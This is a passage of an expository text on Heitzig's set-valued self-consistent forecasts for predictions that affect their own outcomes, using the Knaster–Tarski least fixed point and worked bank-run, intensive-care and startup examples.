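Requiring only that f(C) be one of the numbers in C is too weak. The full range from 0 to 1 always meets this requirement but gives readers no information. In the bank example, {0.1} and {0.9} also meet it, so the oracle must still choose between them. The requirement also doesn't account for readers who narrow the answer down. A depositor who reads "between 0.1 and 0.9" may decide that the truth is near the top and act on that.

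Heitzig therefore considers every subset of the answer that a reader might adopt, works out what would happen if people acted on it, and collects the results:

F(C) = {f(C′) : C′ is a subset of C}.

The answer, a set of probabilities C, must satisfy F(C) = C. Every way of narrowing C down then leads to a probability in C, and every probability in C can come about in this way.

In the intensive-care example, suppose that the patient gets no extra care without a forecast, so the baseline risk is 0.9. The answer must contain 0.9, because the empty set is a subset of every set. Acting on 0.9 triggers extra care and lowers the risk to 0.2, so the answer must also contain 0.2. Acting on 0.2 returns the risk to 0.9, and acting on both numbers leads to one or the other, depending on how the unit reads them. The set {0.2, 0.9} therefore reproduces itself, even though no single number does. It resembles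 the conditional forecast "90 percent without extra care, 20 percent with it", but omits the conditions, which are what a doctor most needs to know.

### Why there is always a smallest answer

The operator F is monotone, meaning that enlarging the answer never removes anything from the collected results. If C is a subset of D, then every subset of C is also a subset of D, so F(C) is a subset of F(D). This holds however people behave, including when the reaction f jumps or is self-defeating.

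The Knaster–Tarski theorem applies to any monotone function on a complete lattice, which is an ordered collection where every group of members has a greatest lower bound and a least upper bound. The subsets of the numbers from 0 to 1, ordered by inclusion, form a complete lattice, with intersections as the greatest lower bounds and unions as the least upper bounds. The theorem guarantees that F has at least one fixed point and that one of its fixed points is a subset of all the others.

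In this proof, a set C is closed off if F(C) is a subset of C. The full range from 0 to 1 is one such set. Let M be the intersection of all such sets.

1. M is a subset of every closed-off set C, so F(M) is a subset of F(C), which is a subset of C. Since F(M) lies inside every closed-off set, it lies inside M.
2. Applying F to both sides shows that F(F(M)) lies inside F(M). So F(M) is itself closed off, and M must lie inside it.
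3. M and F(M) therefore contain each other, which makes them equal. Every other fixed point of F is also closed off, so M lies inside it.

Unlike Brouwer's theorem, this one identifies a natural candidate to report, the smallest fixed point, which Heitzig calls the least fixed point. The oracle can't influence what it is. This fixed point is a set that always contains the baseline, so it can't be empty. If the forecast doesn't affect the event, the set contains only the event's ordinary probability.

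To compute it, the oracle can start with the empty set and apply F repeatedly. The first step gives the baseline, the second adds the result of acting on the baseline, and so on. Every set stays finite, but the work grows quickly, since a set of 20 numbers has about a million subsets. The steps can also approach a number without reaching it. Heitzig therefore requires answers to include their limits, and proves that if f is continuous, the sequence then leads to the least fixed point.

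### From the baseline to a fixed point

The calculation is much simpler if the oracle may answer only with intervals. Heitzig proves that the smallest self-consistent interval then runs from the baseline to the fixed point that repeated substitution would reach from there, provided two conditions hold. The reaction to single numbers must be continuous and never fall as the forecast rises, and the reaction to an interval must lie between the lowest and highest reactions to the numbers in it.

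Suppose that the chance of a run at the example bank is 0.5 if the newspaper prints nothing, and that depositors' reactions to intervals meet the second condition. The first interval contains only 0.5. Since f(0.5) is 0.476, the next runs from 0.476 to 0.5. The lower end then falls to 0.446, to 0.410, and eventually to 0.1, where it stops because f(0.1) = 0.1. The answer is 0.1 to 0.5. The calculation requires only that the curve rise steadily over this range. A depositor who settles on 0.3 helps to produce a true chance of 0.246, and one who settles on 0.5 helps to produce 0.476, both inside the interval.

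In the original example, depositors expected a 0.5 chance of a run, and the resulting chance was 0.476. With 0.476 as the baseline, the interval is 0.1 to 0.476.

Heitzig's main example does not meet the second condition. A founder and her investors ask how likely her startup is to succeed, and forecasts of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would each come true. The fixed points at 0.1 and 0.9 are dynamically stable, and 0.8 is the threshold between them. When the oracle reports a set, the founder responds to the middle of its range, but the wider the range, the more her uncertainty pulls the chance of success towards the baseline of 0.4. If the oracle reported the whole range from 0.1 to 0.9, she would succeed about 41 percent of the time.

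If the answer need not be an interval, the least answer fills the range from 0.10 to about 0.26 and includes scattered points up to 0.40. It contains one of the three self-consistent forecasts but misses the two optimistic ones, because the baseline lies below the threshold and the calculation never crosses it. Heitzig also offers an even-handed variant, the smallest self-consistent set that contains the baseline and every self-consistent single number. For the startup, this set runs from 0.10 to 0.90.

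### How much depends on the baseline?

At the bank, the interval answer changes abruptly when the baseline crosses 0.6.

| Chance of a run with no announcement | Interval answer |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 to 0.1 |
| 0.50 | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| 0.59 | 0.1 to 0.59 |
| 0.60 | 0.6 only |
| 0.61 | 0.61 to 0.9 |
| 0.95 | 0.9 to 0.95 |

The answers for baselines of 0.59 and 0.61 have no number in common. The baseline plays the same role as the starting point in repeated substitution, but it is meant to be a fact about the world rather than the oracle's choice. It is hard to measure, because a researcher would need about 9,600 similar banks with no forecast to tell a baseline of 0.61 from one of 0.60 with a margin of two standard errors. If people remember the oracle's past forecasts, those forecasts have already affected the baseline.

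Heitzig defends leaving out the fixed points on the far side of the threshold because someone who starts at the baseline and keeps asking for an updated forecast will never reach them. That holds for step-by-step revision, but a trusted newspaper can calculate a distant fixed point privately and print it. With a baseline of 0.61, a fully believed forecast of 0.1 would come true and save the bank, but depositors couldn't tell this from the interval of 0.61 to 0.9.

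The even-handed variant would mention it. But as Heitzig acknowledges, someone has to choose between the two versions and decide whether to allow all sets or only intervals. Designers make these decisions before anyone asks a question, just as a Scaffold's criteria are written in advance. Heitzig offers his rule as one that a Scaffold could use, although a Scaffold releases a single output. The rule has an advantage over "prefer less harm" because it doesn't refer to anyone's values, but it ignores the difference between a calm bank and a failed one.

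### How useful is a wide answer?

An interval of 0.1 to 0.5 is informative because it rules out a run being more likely than not. The even-handed interval for the same bank is 0.1 to 0.9, which suggests that the oracle knows almost nothing, even though it may know the curve exactly. A list of the three fixed points, noting which are stable, would convey far more. It wouldn't satisfy Heitzig's equation, because a depositor unsure whether to believe 0.1 or 0.9 might act on 0.5 and help to produce a chance of 0.476, which isn't on the list. For most readers, knowing the possibilities seems more important than satisfying the equation.

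Wide answers may also affect people in ways that a forecaster can't easily predict. Suppose the newspaper prints "10 to 50 percent", and the vagueness alarms depositors so much that they withdraw as if the chance were 0.65. The true chance is then 0.66, outside the interval and past the threshold for a run. A self-consistent interval would have to stretch to 0.9 to allow for this. Calculating it requires knowing how people would react to answers the oracle has never given. Heitzig lists this as an open question, since outcomes only follow the answer that the oracle reported.

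A wide range is most useful to someone who can act on the worst case alone. Heitzig suggests that a guardrail could use the top of a range of probabilities of harm to decide whether to release an answer, withhold it or refer it to a person. A wide range is less useful to a bank depositor, because whether it makes sense to withdraw depends on what the other depositors will do. An answer of "10 to 90 percent" leaves each depositor guessing which part of the range the others will believe, while a single trusted number would tell them what the others believe.
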